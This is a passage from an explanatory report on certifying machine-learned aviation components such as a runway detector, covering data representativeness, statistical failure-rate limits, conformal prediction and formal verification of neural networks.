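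The percentages also depend on the size of the bins. If Stefani and colleagues had doubled the width of every bin, the 192,000 combinations would have become 24,000, and coverage would almost certainly have risen without any new records. A bin also counts as filled once it has one record, but one record shows only that someone tried that combination, not that the network gave the right advice. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

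In this example, filling the gaps would hardly affect representativeness, because one new record for each of the 74,415 empty combinations would enlarge the data by less than 4 percent. But the data would become less representative if engineers added enough records to measure how often the network fails in each combination. At 100 records per empty combination, they would add 7.4 million records, nearly four times the original number, and many would describe encounters that almost never happen.

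### Measuring representativeness

Representativeness is harder to check than completeness because it requires a second distribution for comparison. Delseny and colleagues note that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. They think the difficulty depends on the task. The nearly 90,000 images in one study of breast cancer detection all showed the same part of the body, were taken under a controlled procedure, and differed mainly for known reasons such as age and body size, so researchers can sample such a population sensibly. For cameras in an open environment, they hold that developers cannot guarantee representativeness in advance and can only detect some cases where it is missing.

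In their August paper, Stefani and colleagues compared simulated collision encounters with a target distribution for each input. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of cases that should fall in bin x and Q(x) is the share that does. D is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the data lack cases that the target says are common. Stefani and colleagues proposed to treat values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, because EASA sets no threshold.

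Data can cover nearly all of a range and still have the wrong proportions. The relative altitudes in the data filled about 90 percent of the bins but matched their target poorly, with D at 1.04. In nearly all the encounters, the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other vertically, whereas the target spread them over 2,800 feet in each direction. The times until closest approach filled every bin and matched their target almost perfectly, with D at 0.0002.

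This shows that the check can reveal a mismatch between the data and the target, but not which of them is wrong. Stefani and colleagues chose a bell curve as the target for altitude, using expert judgement and no measurements of real encounters, so the target could be wrong as easily as the data. They also checked each input separately. A runway data set could pass such a check with the right shares of wet runways and low sun, yet contain no approach to a wet runway in low sun.

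Common statistical tests can mislead when a dataset is very large. EASA mentions the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference between two distributions. With nearly two million records, even a trivial difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the test rejected the times until closest approach although their distribution was almost ideal. Stefani and colleagues therefore also reported Cramér's V, which adjusts the chi-squared value for sample size. Their figures for V look doubtful. They give a V of 0.0013 for those times, which by their own formula implies a chi-squared value of about 3 at most. Chance alone would produce a value of about 99 with 100 bins, so the times should have passed the test.

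### Scarce recordings and simulated ones

Much of the data needed for a certification argument does not exist or is not available. Near-collisions involving airliners are too dangerous to stage for recording. Companies keep their recordings private, and armed forces classify theirs. Airbus supplied some of the data and models for the MLEAP project, and the consortium removed confidential details from the public report.

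Labelling adds to the work. Ten thousand approaches at 670 images each produce 6.7 million images. At half a minute per image, labelling them would take one person about 56,000 hours, or roughly thirty years of full-time work.

Gaps in the data are seldom random. Test crews stay on the ground in bad weather, and a recorder that fails in the cold loses mostly winter flights, so manufacturers have the fewest images of the conditions that worry them most. Delseny and colleagues warn that data missing for a systematic reason generally bias a model more than data missing by chance.

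Simulation can produce images of any runway approach in any light, with exact labels because the program sets the runway's position. But the images include only the effects that programmers modelled. If they left out the way a thin film of water reflects the sky, that reflection will be missing from every image of a wet runway, however many are generated.

The collision-avoidance simulations had a similar weakness, though they involved no images. In the vertical encounters, the other aircraft always flew level, and in the horizontal ones, the system's own aircraft never changed speed. These simplifications were reasonable for the original experiments, but they removed variation found in real traffic, and more runs of the same simulator would not restore it. Stefani and colleagues therefore advise engineers to take target distributions from real operations where they can, and to use simulation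 only when no such data exist.

Makers of a camera system can measure the gap between simulated and real performance by pairing images. They fly real approaches, render the same approaches from the recorded positions and weather, and run the detector on both. If it fails more often on the real images, the simulated results are too optimistic by at least that much for those conditions. The makers can easily pair images of ordinary approaches, but they have few real images of dangerous ones, which is why they turned to simulation. The comparison is therefore least informative for dangerous approaches, where they need it most and where the gap may well be wider.

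### The MLEAP project

The broadest trial of methods for these problems in aviation was MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). The European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded it, and EASA managed it. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the consortium's opinions and does not commit EASA. Numalis sells a tool for one of the kinds of analysis the project reviewed.

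The consortium worked on three applications:

- **Speech to text:** transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions despite noise and accents, with a target of at most 10 percent of words wrong.
- **Visual inspection:** finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft in images, with a target of 95 percent accuracy.
- **ACAS Xu:** advising drones on how to avoid other aircraft, with a network that should reproduce existing tables of advice completely.

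The targets for the first two are far from the failure rates required for critical aircraft functions. ACAS Xu is closer in purpose, but it is an unusually convenient case because, unlike a runway detector, it has tables that already contain the right answer for each listed input.

The consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and identified over fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. It tested methods on small datasets, then larger ones, and finally the three applications. Some methods measured how evenly the data was spread over categories, others identified the directions in which it varied most, and others examined which neurons it activated. None isolated the influence of even a few of the factors. The methods gave useful results for tables and images, but not for numerical representations of speech. Galibert and colleagues describe the information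 from all the methods as fuzzy and say it needs expert analysis.

The consortium applied a checklist for the risk of bias to two existing research data sets, as if they were meant for building products. One set, of weeds, contained 4 of the 281 species in its target population. The other, of voices recorded from French television for a system to compare suspects' voices, included no teenagers and only people in executive or intellectual professions. Both sets failed the check, though they were suitable for the research they were made for.

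The consortium also had to decide whom the voice data should represent. Because the system would be used on suspects, the options included the prison population as well as the whole French population over 13. The consortium chose the general population, because data that mirrored the prisons could lead the system to treat some groups unfairly. Statistics could not have settled this question. The makers of the runway detector face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether their data should represent one airline's landings or every landing that the aircraft's approval would permit.

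The consortium tested mathematical bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse a model could do on new data than on the available data. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep networks, which a camera system would need. The consortium also found that formal proofs of robustness usually hold only near particular inputs, and recommended combining them with statistical tests and trials.

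The final report judges the management of data quality to be at a "low degree of maturity". It advises developers never to rely on a single method, and to examine the data both before training and afterwards, when the model's errors can reveal unnoticed gaps. As a reasonable first step, the report EASA published proposes that designers document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness, which method they used and why. Experts would then judge whether the case is sound. For the runway detector, experts would therefore use measurements to help them judge the second premise, that the data cover the ODD, because no available measurement can establish it alone.

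## From test results to failure rates

The third premise of the argument for the runway detector is that its test results carry over to operation. The makers know how often the detector places the corners within tolerance on test images, for example 99.6 percent of the time, but the authority wants to know how often a landing will go wrong.

Generalisation is performance on unseen inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Let R be the detector's true error rate, the probability that it gets a random image from that distribution wrong. Nobody can calculate R exactly, so the makers estimate it from images they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is R minus the error rate on the training images. A detector that errs on 0.1 percent of its training images and 0.4 percent of new ones has a gap of 0.3 percentage points. One that errs on 30 percent of both has no gap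 but is useless, so the authority needs a limit on R as well as on the gap. Any such limit assumes that the test images are representative of those the detector will meet in service.

### Trials without failure

Suppose that each trial in a test fails independently with probability p. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5 percent, and a system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to succeed in every trial. After n trials without failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. If one of the n trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

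If each hour of operation counts as one trial, the limit gives these test times:

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3,400 years |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths at no higher a rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components. That standard would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a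 car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass half the time.

Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20 percent. That takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further to produce the same number of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

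A fleet larger than the assumed hundred cars would cover the distance sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor calculates that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but customers would probably own a fleet of that size, so the evidence would arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. The makers would also have to leave the software unchanged for 14 years, or argue that miles driven with one version count towards the next.

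### Margins on a test score

A detector that reads camera images will make some errors in any large test. Let R̂ be its error rate on n independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the true rate R is much worse:

P(R − R̂ > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

If the makers accept a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the margin ε is √(ln 20 / 2n). With 10,000 test images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A detector with a measured error rate of 0.4 percent could therefore have a true rate of up to 1.6 percent.

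The margin is wide because the inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including those near 50 percent, where test scores vary most. When errors are rare, the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in independent trials, gives a tighter limit. For 40 errors in 10,000 images the limit is about 0.52 percent, and for no errors it is 0.03 percent. The Hoeffding margin also shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the makers would need about 15 billion images to reduce it to 10⁻⁵.

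### Limits from model complexity

Researchers have also tried to limit R using the training data. Training searches an enormous number of possible weights and keeps a set that fits the examples well, so some of the fit may be luck. A limit that allows for this must hold for every model that training could have chosen. If there are M such models, the margin becomes

ε = √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, derives limits of this type and explains why they are often vacuous for modern networks, meaning that any model would satisfy them. For example, a network with a million weights of 32 bits each has M = 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is 3.3, so the makers could conclude only that the error rate is at most about 330 percent.

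More refined measures of complexity have similar problems. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a model with a VC dimension of 10⁵ would need around 10¹⁵ training examples for a margin of 10⁻⁵. Other limits use the size of the weights, but *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these limits often grow exponentially with the number of layers. Galibert and colleagues report that some measures based on weight size are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a better score can go with worse performance on new data.

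Work in 2026 has produced tighter limits:

- *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* derives limits for the particular network that training produces, instead of one limit for all possible networks.
- *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) uses a form of training that adds noise so that no single example has much influence, which restricts how much a network can memorise. It obtains limits below 100 percent for standard deep networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.
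- Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, avoid measuring the complexity of the weights at all.

Göring and colleagues build a simple classifier that uses the list of numbers a network computes for each image just before its final answer. The classifier compares an image's numbers with those of labelled images and picks the most common label among the closest matches. The researchers then measure how often the classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network changes its answer when part of the training data is removed. They add a statistical margin to each rate and sum the results to get an upper limit on the network's error rate.

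On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this limit came within 8.0 percentage points of the measured error rate. The limit was closer when the numbers came from DINOv2, a network already trained on other images. It was 1.4 percent on CIFAR-10, where the measured error rate was 0.9 percent, and 23.1 percent on ImageNet, where the measured rate was 20.9 percent. But these two limits apply to the simple classifier, not to a network's own answers.

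This advances the theory, but it gives the runway detector's makers little that they could not get from an ordinary test. They will have a labelled test set anyway, and with 10,000 independent images Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 points, compared with 8.0 for the trained network on CIFAR-10. Göring and colleagues also assume that all the images are independent draws from one distribution. Their limit for ImageNet-V2, a newer collection, does not cover a move from the old images to the new ones, because they built and evaluated the classifier on images from that collection. They nevertheless describe these results as an extension to changed conditions.

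### Conformal prediction

An autopilot cannot use a single error rate to determine how reliable the detector's answer is for a particular image. Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each answer, but these scores often overestimate or underestimate the true uncertainty, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025). Conformal prediction instead uses the detector's past errors to put a margin around each answer.

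Zouzou and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, applied it to a landing system in which one network draws a box around the runway and a later stage looks for the corners inside the box. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the later stage may not find enough corners to work out the aircraft's position. For the left edge of the box and a target of 90 percent, the method works as follows:

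1. The engineers set aside 999 labelled images that they did not use in training.
2. On each image, they measure how many pixels the true edge lies outside the predicted one. The number is negative if the true edge lies inside.
3. They sort the 999 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 900th.
4. On every new image, they move the predicted edge outwards by that amount.

The new image's error brings the total to 1,000. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 900th calibration error. This holds for any network, however badly trained, but a poor network will need wide margins.

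Zouzou and colleagues enlarged the detected boxes, aiming for at least 70 percent of them to contain the whole runway. They divided the permitted 30 percent error rate equally among a box's four edges and calculated a margin for each edge that allows it to fail on 7.5 percent of images. For two detectors and two ways of setting the margin, between 73.9 and 77.1 percent of the enlarged boxes did so. Coverage can exceed the target because several edges may fail on the same image.

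The unmodified detectors scored 97 and 98 percent on a standard measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the runway well enough, but only about 1 percent when the box also had to contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels, raised the second score to between 53 and 57 percent. A detector can therefore score well on a test that does not measure the property the next stage of the system depends on.

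A target of 70 percent is too low for a landing, and raising it requires more data. To allow an error rate of α over four edges, the engineers need at least 4/α − 1 calibration images, or about 400,000 for α = 10⁻⁵. With fewer images, the required rank would exceed the number of recorded errors, and only a box that filled the entire image would satisfy the guarantee. Conformal prediction therefore requires about as much data to bound a low failure rate as a test without failures does.

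The guarantee is also an average over all images. Suppose 5 percent of images show a low sun and the target is 90 percent coverage. If the box contains the runway in 95 percent of the other images and in none of the low-sun images, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90 percent. The system meets its target even though it fails whenever the sun is low. Engineers can calibrate separately for low sun if they know it matters and have enough images of it.

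The other weakness is the assumption of exchangeability. If the calibration images come from summer flights and the aircraft lands in winter, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the calibration data matching the conditions of use.

### From images to landings

These methods put an upper limit on the detector's error rate per image, but safety targets are set per landing or per hour of flight. Suppose a faster camera takes 27 images a second instead of ten, so that an approach that gave 670 images now gives about 1,800. If the detector gets all of them right, the 3/n rule seems to put its error rate below 0.17 percent. But the extra images add almost no information, because they show the same approach to the same runway in the same light. If the whole approach counts as one trial, a success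 shows only that the failure rate per approach is below 95 percent, since a system that failed 95 percent of the time would still succeed once in twenty approaches.

The 1,800 images from one approach count as somewhere between one and 1,800 independent trials, depending on how similar the errors within the approach are. Survey statisticians treat m observations from a cluster, with an average correlation of ρ, as equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the 1,800 images are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The makers would learn more from flying to another airport than from recording more images of the same approach.

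Counting every image the model gets wrong as a failure would be too strict, since the aircraft can discard an isolated error by comparing neighbouring images. Missed runways and misplaced ones also need separate error rates, because a combined rate cannot be compared with the safety target for either.

The failure rate per hour also depends on how often the situation arises. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to recognise one obstacle in a thousand. It would fail 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it might meet one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it might meet one an hour. The same model would fail 60 times as often per hour in the city, even with the same score on every test.

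### Targets for an aircraft braking system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a 2025 paper by Ganesh Pai of KBR, a NASA contractor, works in the opposite direction, from the safety target to the score a model needs. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network checks the footage for "No Entry" signs. The pilots also watch for the signs, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment used this target to derive a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

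The network has several chances to detect each sign. At 30 knots, an aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, including three seconds for the pilot to react. If the camera must detect the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres to confirm it, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The system examines twelve images in that time and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them.

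The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If q is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is the sum

Σ C(12, k) qᵏ (1 − q)^(12−k), for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the probability down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus be good enough.

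He then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many test images the developers need. He sets the margin at 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1. To keep the chance of exceeding that margin in either direction to 0.1 percent, the developers need at least 26,393 independent images, which a company could collect.

The calculation is valid only if the network's misses are independent from one image to the next. But twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show nearly the same scene, so if glare hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the network misses one sign in ten in all twelve images and detects the other nine in every image. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, as required, but the system misses 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

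Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set requirements, and that developers must verify the finished component on realistic sequences of images. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a component that does at least as well as the random model will be safe. This is true if the component does as well on whole sequences, but a good score on single images does not establish that, as the worst case shows.

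Pai also requires a limit per taxi operation, and this is the requirement that protects the aircraft. To verify it without the assumption, the developers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no missed warnings. That is expensive but possible, because the pilots also keep a lookout, which allows a less strict target. For a landing system with a target of 10⁻⁹, the same test would take three billion approaches. Pai's requirements also leave out false alarms, which he notes makes them too optimistic.

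### Testing or process

Engineers disagree about what follows from numbers like three billion. Some conclude that testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability, so nobody should rely on a learned component whose failure could be catastrophic. Delseny and colleagues agree that counting failures cannot establish the probability of very rare events. They prefer to treat such a probability as a degree of belief, which an analyst builds from knowledge of the system and the measured failure rates of its parts. For a learned component, much of that knowledge is missing, so the resulting number may reflect little more than the analyst's confidence.

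Defenders of learned components reply that conventional software has never passed such a test either, because aviation's standards, as Pai notes, deliberately require a rigorous process instead. No authority waits for three billion failure-free hours before it approves an autopilot. If a process is enough for written code, the defenders argue, it is unfair to demand statistical proof for a neural network.

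The reply is right about conventional software. A process can justify trust in written code because reviewers can compare the code with its requirements, and a corrected mistake usually stays corrected. Decades of service also suggest that software developed this way rarely causes accidents. But a learned model can err even when everyone followed the process perfectly. Retraining it to remove one error changes weights throughout the network and may introduce new errors elsewhere. A process for developing learned models therefore has to measure the errors that remain as well as remove mistakes.

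EASA's proposed process for learned components does include such measurements. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. Galibert and colleagues describe how EASA adds a second V for the learned part, making a W. Developers prepare and check the data, train the model and verify it. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. They also verify the data and the training independently.

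For this to support a safety claim, the developers would need evidence that the steps reduce failures. They could train several detectors under looser and stricter versions of the process and compare them on approaches that none of the teams had seen. They would also have to examine the remaining errors. Galibert and colleagues point out that 95 percent accuracy means little until somebody knows how the other 5 percent is distributed. Software that compares successive images can remove most of the errors if they are scattered over many approaches, but not if they all occur on wet runways. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing generalisation bounds with statistical tests, simulated scenarios, conformal prediction and analysis of individual errors.

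Even with a good process, the rest of the aircraft would have to meet a large part of the target. If the runway detector completed 3,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error, its makers could claim a dangerous-error rate below one in a thousand approaches. To reach one in a billion, the system's rate would have to be a million times lower, and that reduction would have to come from redundant sensors or other protection outside the network.

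## Robustness to small changes in the input

The fourth premise of the argument for the runway detector is that small changes in the input do no harm. Rain may leave a faint smear on the lens, or a replacement camera may show slightly warmer colours. A person would still see the same runway, and the detector should report its corners in the same place. If the camera's 512 pixels span 40 degrees, one pixel covers about four metres at a distance of three kilometres, so a shift of ten pixels is an error of about forty metres.

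EASA separates three properties that engineers easily confuse. One is the stability of the training procedure. If the makers replace a few images, correct some labels or start from different random weights during development, they should get a detector that behaves much the same. Suppose they train ten detectors on the same images from different random weights. All ten might err on about 0.4 percent of test images, yet three might misplace the corners whenever an old edge line shows through. Only one detector will be used in flight, but the makers will probably retrain it one day, and their old evidence will be more useful if the procedure is stable. Disagreement among the ten also helps identify images for which the data do not determine the answer. Readable models are not automatically more stable. Delseny and colleagues, for example, list instability as a drawback of decision trees.

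A trained model is stable if small fluctuations in the frozen detector's input, for example from sensor noise, hardly change its output. EASA wants applicants to verify this throughout the component's operational design domain (ODD), including its edges and corners.

Robustness in adverse conditions covers harsher changes, such as snow and fog. The output may change as long as it stays acceptable. In thick fog, for example, "no runway found" is acceptable because the pilots can climb away.

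Researchers usually work with a formal version of model stability called local robustness. A classifier h is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of ε = 1/255 lets each red, green and blue value rise or fall independently by up to one of the scale's 255 steps. For corner positions, the requirement becomes ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖∞ ≤ η, where η might be two pixels. Neither formula requires the output to be correct, so a detector that always reports the same four corners satisfies both for every ε.

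### Adversarial and natural changes

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. They find them with the same calculus used in training, but they adjust the pixels to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

Such tiny changes can matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is the sum of the runway detector's 786,432 input values, each multiplied by 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker moves every value by one level (1/255) in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 786,432 × 0.001 / 255, or about 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.0035.

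Adversarial examples are a poor guide to how often a detector will fail in service, because changes caused by weather are not chosen to produce errors. But they show that a network can be accurate on average and still fail on inputs very close to ordinary ones.

Among natural changes, dim light adds noise, vibration blurs the image, and rain adds streaks. Dirt on the lens is harder to handle because it stays in the same place in every image, so software that compares successive images will not remove the error. The makers can add each effect to their test images in increasing strength and record when the corners move too far, though artificial rain may not match real rain.

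*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, including networks that recognise German traffic signs. One of these networks correctly classified 96.5 percent of German test images, 88.2 percent of Belgian ones and 81.5 percent of Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only the types of sign that the countries share. The drop reflects combined differences in cameras, light and sign design, so it cannot be attributed to one cause.

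Worst-case changes did much more damage. The competition tested three such networks on three images each, with five limits on the size of the change, from 1 to 15 levels. In 36 of the 45 cases, the winning program found an altered image that changed the network's answer. No program proved the network robust in any of the other nine.

Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence of robustness. In another part of the competition, the designers had hidden counterexamples from standard search methods in many of the 60 questions. The two strongest programs found 45 and 39 of them, while a well-regarded competitor found seven.

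### Exact verification and the ACAS Xu networks

Exact verification aims to prove that no bad input exists, or to find one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which worried engineers because certified avionics have little memory. The table could be replaced by 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

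Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Between the inputs and the scores, the network has six layers with 300 units in total. Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

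If engineers fix which units are on or off, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard software can decide whether any input breaks a given rule. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of the combinations:

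1. The engineers write down the opposite of the property they want, so that a solution would be a counterexample.
2. The algorithm assigns a value to every variable and lets the units break the ReLU rule for the time being.
3. It repairs one violation at a time, and tightens the limits on each variable as it goes.
4. If it has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off.
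5. It stops when it has a valid counterexample or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the units, the tighter limits left the rest with only one possible state.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
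| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never ranks worst | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

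Engineers accepted that "clear of conflict" ranked worst in some distant encounters, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The violation after "weak left" confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain that network. People have to decide whether a formula expresses what they want, because verification can only establish whether the network obeys it.

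Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points on one network. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1. At another, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the limit lies between those radii. Someone probably has to set the acceptable radius separately for each point and justify each choice.

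By 2026, the same networks had become easy to check. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs settled all 186 standard questions about them, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Faster hardware and better methods both contributed to the improvement.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates limits on the output without trying every on-off combination. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

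y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and its makers want to prove that y is never negative. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. The method fails to prove the property because it treats the two units as independent. For y to equal −1, x would have to be −1 in the first unit and 1 in the second.

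Linear bound propagation keeps track of their common input. Since x + 1 is never negative here, ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line between its end points, (x + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0,

which proves the property.

In a large network, many units need such a straight-line estimate, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer. Branch-and-bound reduces this slack by splitting the problem, as Reluplex does. If x is at most 0, ReLU(x) is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is at least 0, plain intervals bound y between 0 and 2, so even the crude method succeeds after one split. A verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time.

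The best programs in the 2025 and 2026 competitions combined linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The overall winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois leads. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on some of the vision networks were:

| Network | Permitted change | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
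|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | Bounded change to the image | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers, at most 76,000 weights | 1 level in every value | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

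Contributors chose the questions, so these figures do not measure the share of all images on which each network is robust. For the transformers, the contributors removed images on which robustness was easy to prove and those for which they could find a counterexample. A network with more weights is not necessarily harder to verify. α,β-CROWN handled a classifier with 138 million weights more completely than transformers with under 80,000, whose arithmetic is harder to bound with straight lines.

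Of these networks, the object detector comes closest to the runway example, but the runway detector's 512 × 512 image has 97 times as many pixels as its input. The property tested also requires only that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, whereas the autopilot needs a limit on how far each corner moves. A smaller track of the competition included a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million input values, more than the runway detector has. Four programs found counterexamples for all six questions about it, which shows that they can find counterexamples in a network of that size, but not that they can prove that none exist. Tambon and colleagues criticised earlier research for testing on too few kinds of data and model. The competition has since added aircraft maintenance, power grids and generated images, but many of its vision tasks still use pictures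 32 or 64 pixels wide.

Verifiers, like other software, have faults. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any rival. This may be a real advance, but the organisers marked down ten of ACT's other answers, and because known counterexamples had been removed, there were few ways to catch a false proof. When programs disagree, the organisers count a proof as wrong only if another program produces a valid counterexample.

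They hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that others can check. This would suit certification well, since an authority would need to trust only the checker, and how the verifier was written would matter less. Vibecheck, for example, finished second with no incorrect answers, and two researchers built it in two months, largely by instructing an AI coding assistant.

### What robust training costs

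Developers can train a network to be easier to prove robust. Instead of the average loss on the training images, they minimise the average of the worst loss near each image:

(1/n) Σ max L(h_θ(x′), uᵢ), where the maximum is over all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network. Adversarial training approximates it from below by searching for a bad x′, and certified training uses an upper limit from bound propagation. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained with a combination of both approaches. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that the classification is robust.

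| Images and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the radius from two levels to eight lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Even the network for two levels misclassifies about one image in six. The classifier that Göring and colleagues built on DINOv2 misclassified fewer than one in a hundred, although it used features learned from many other images.

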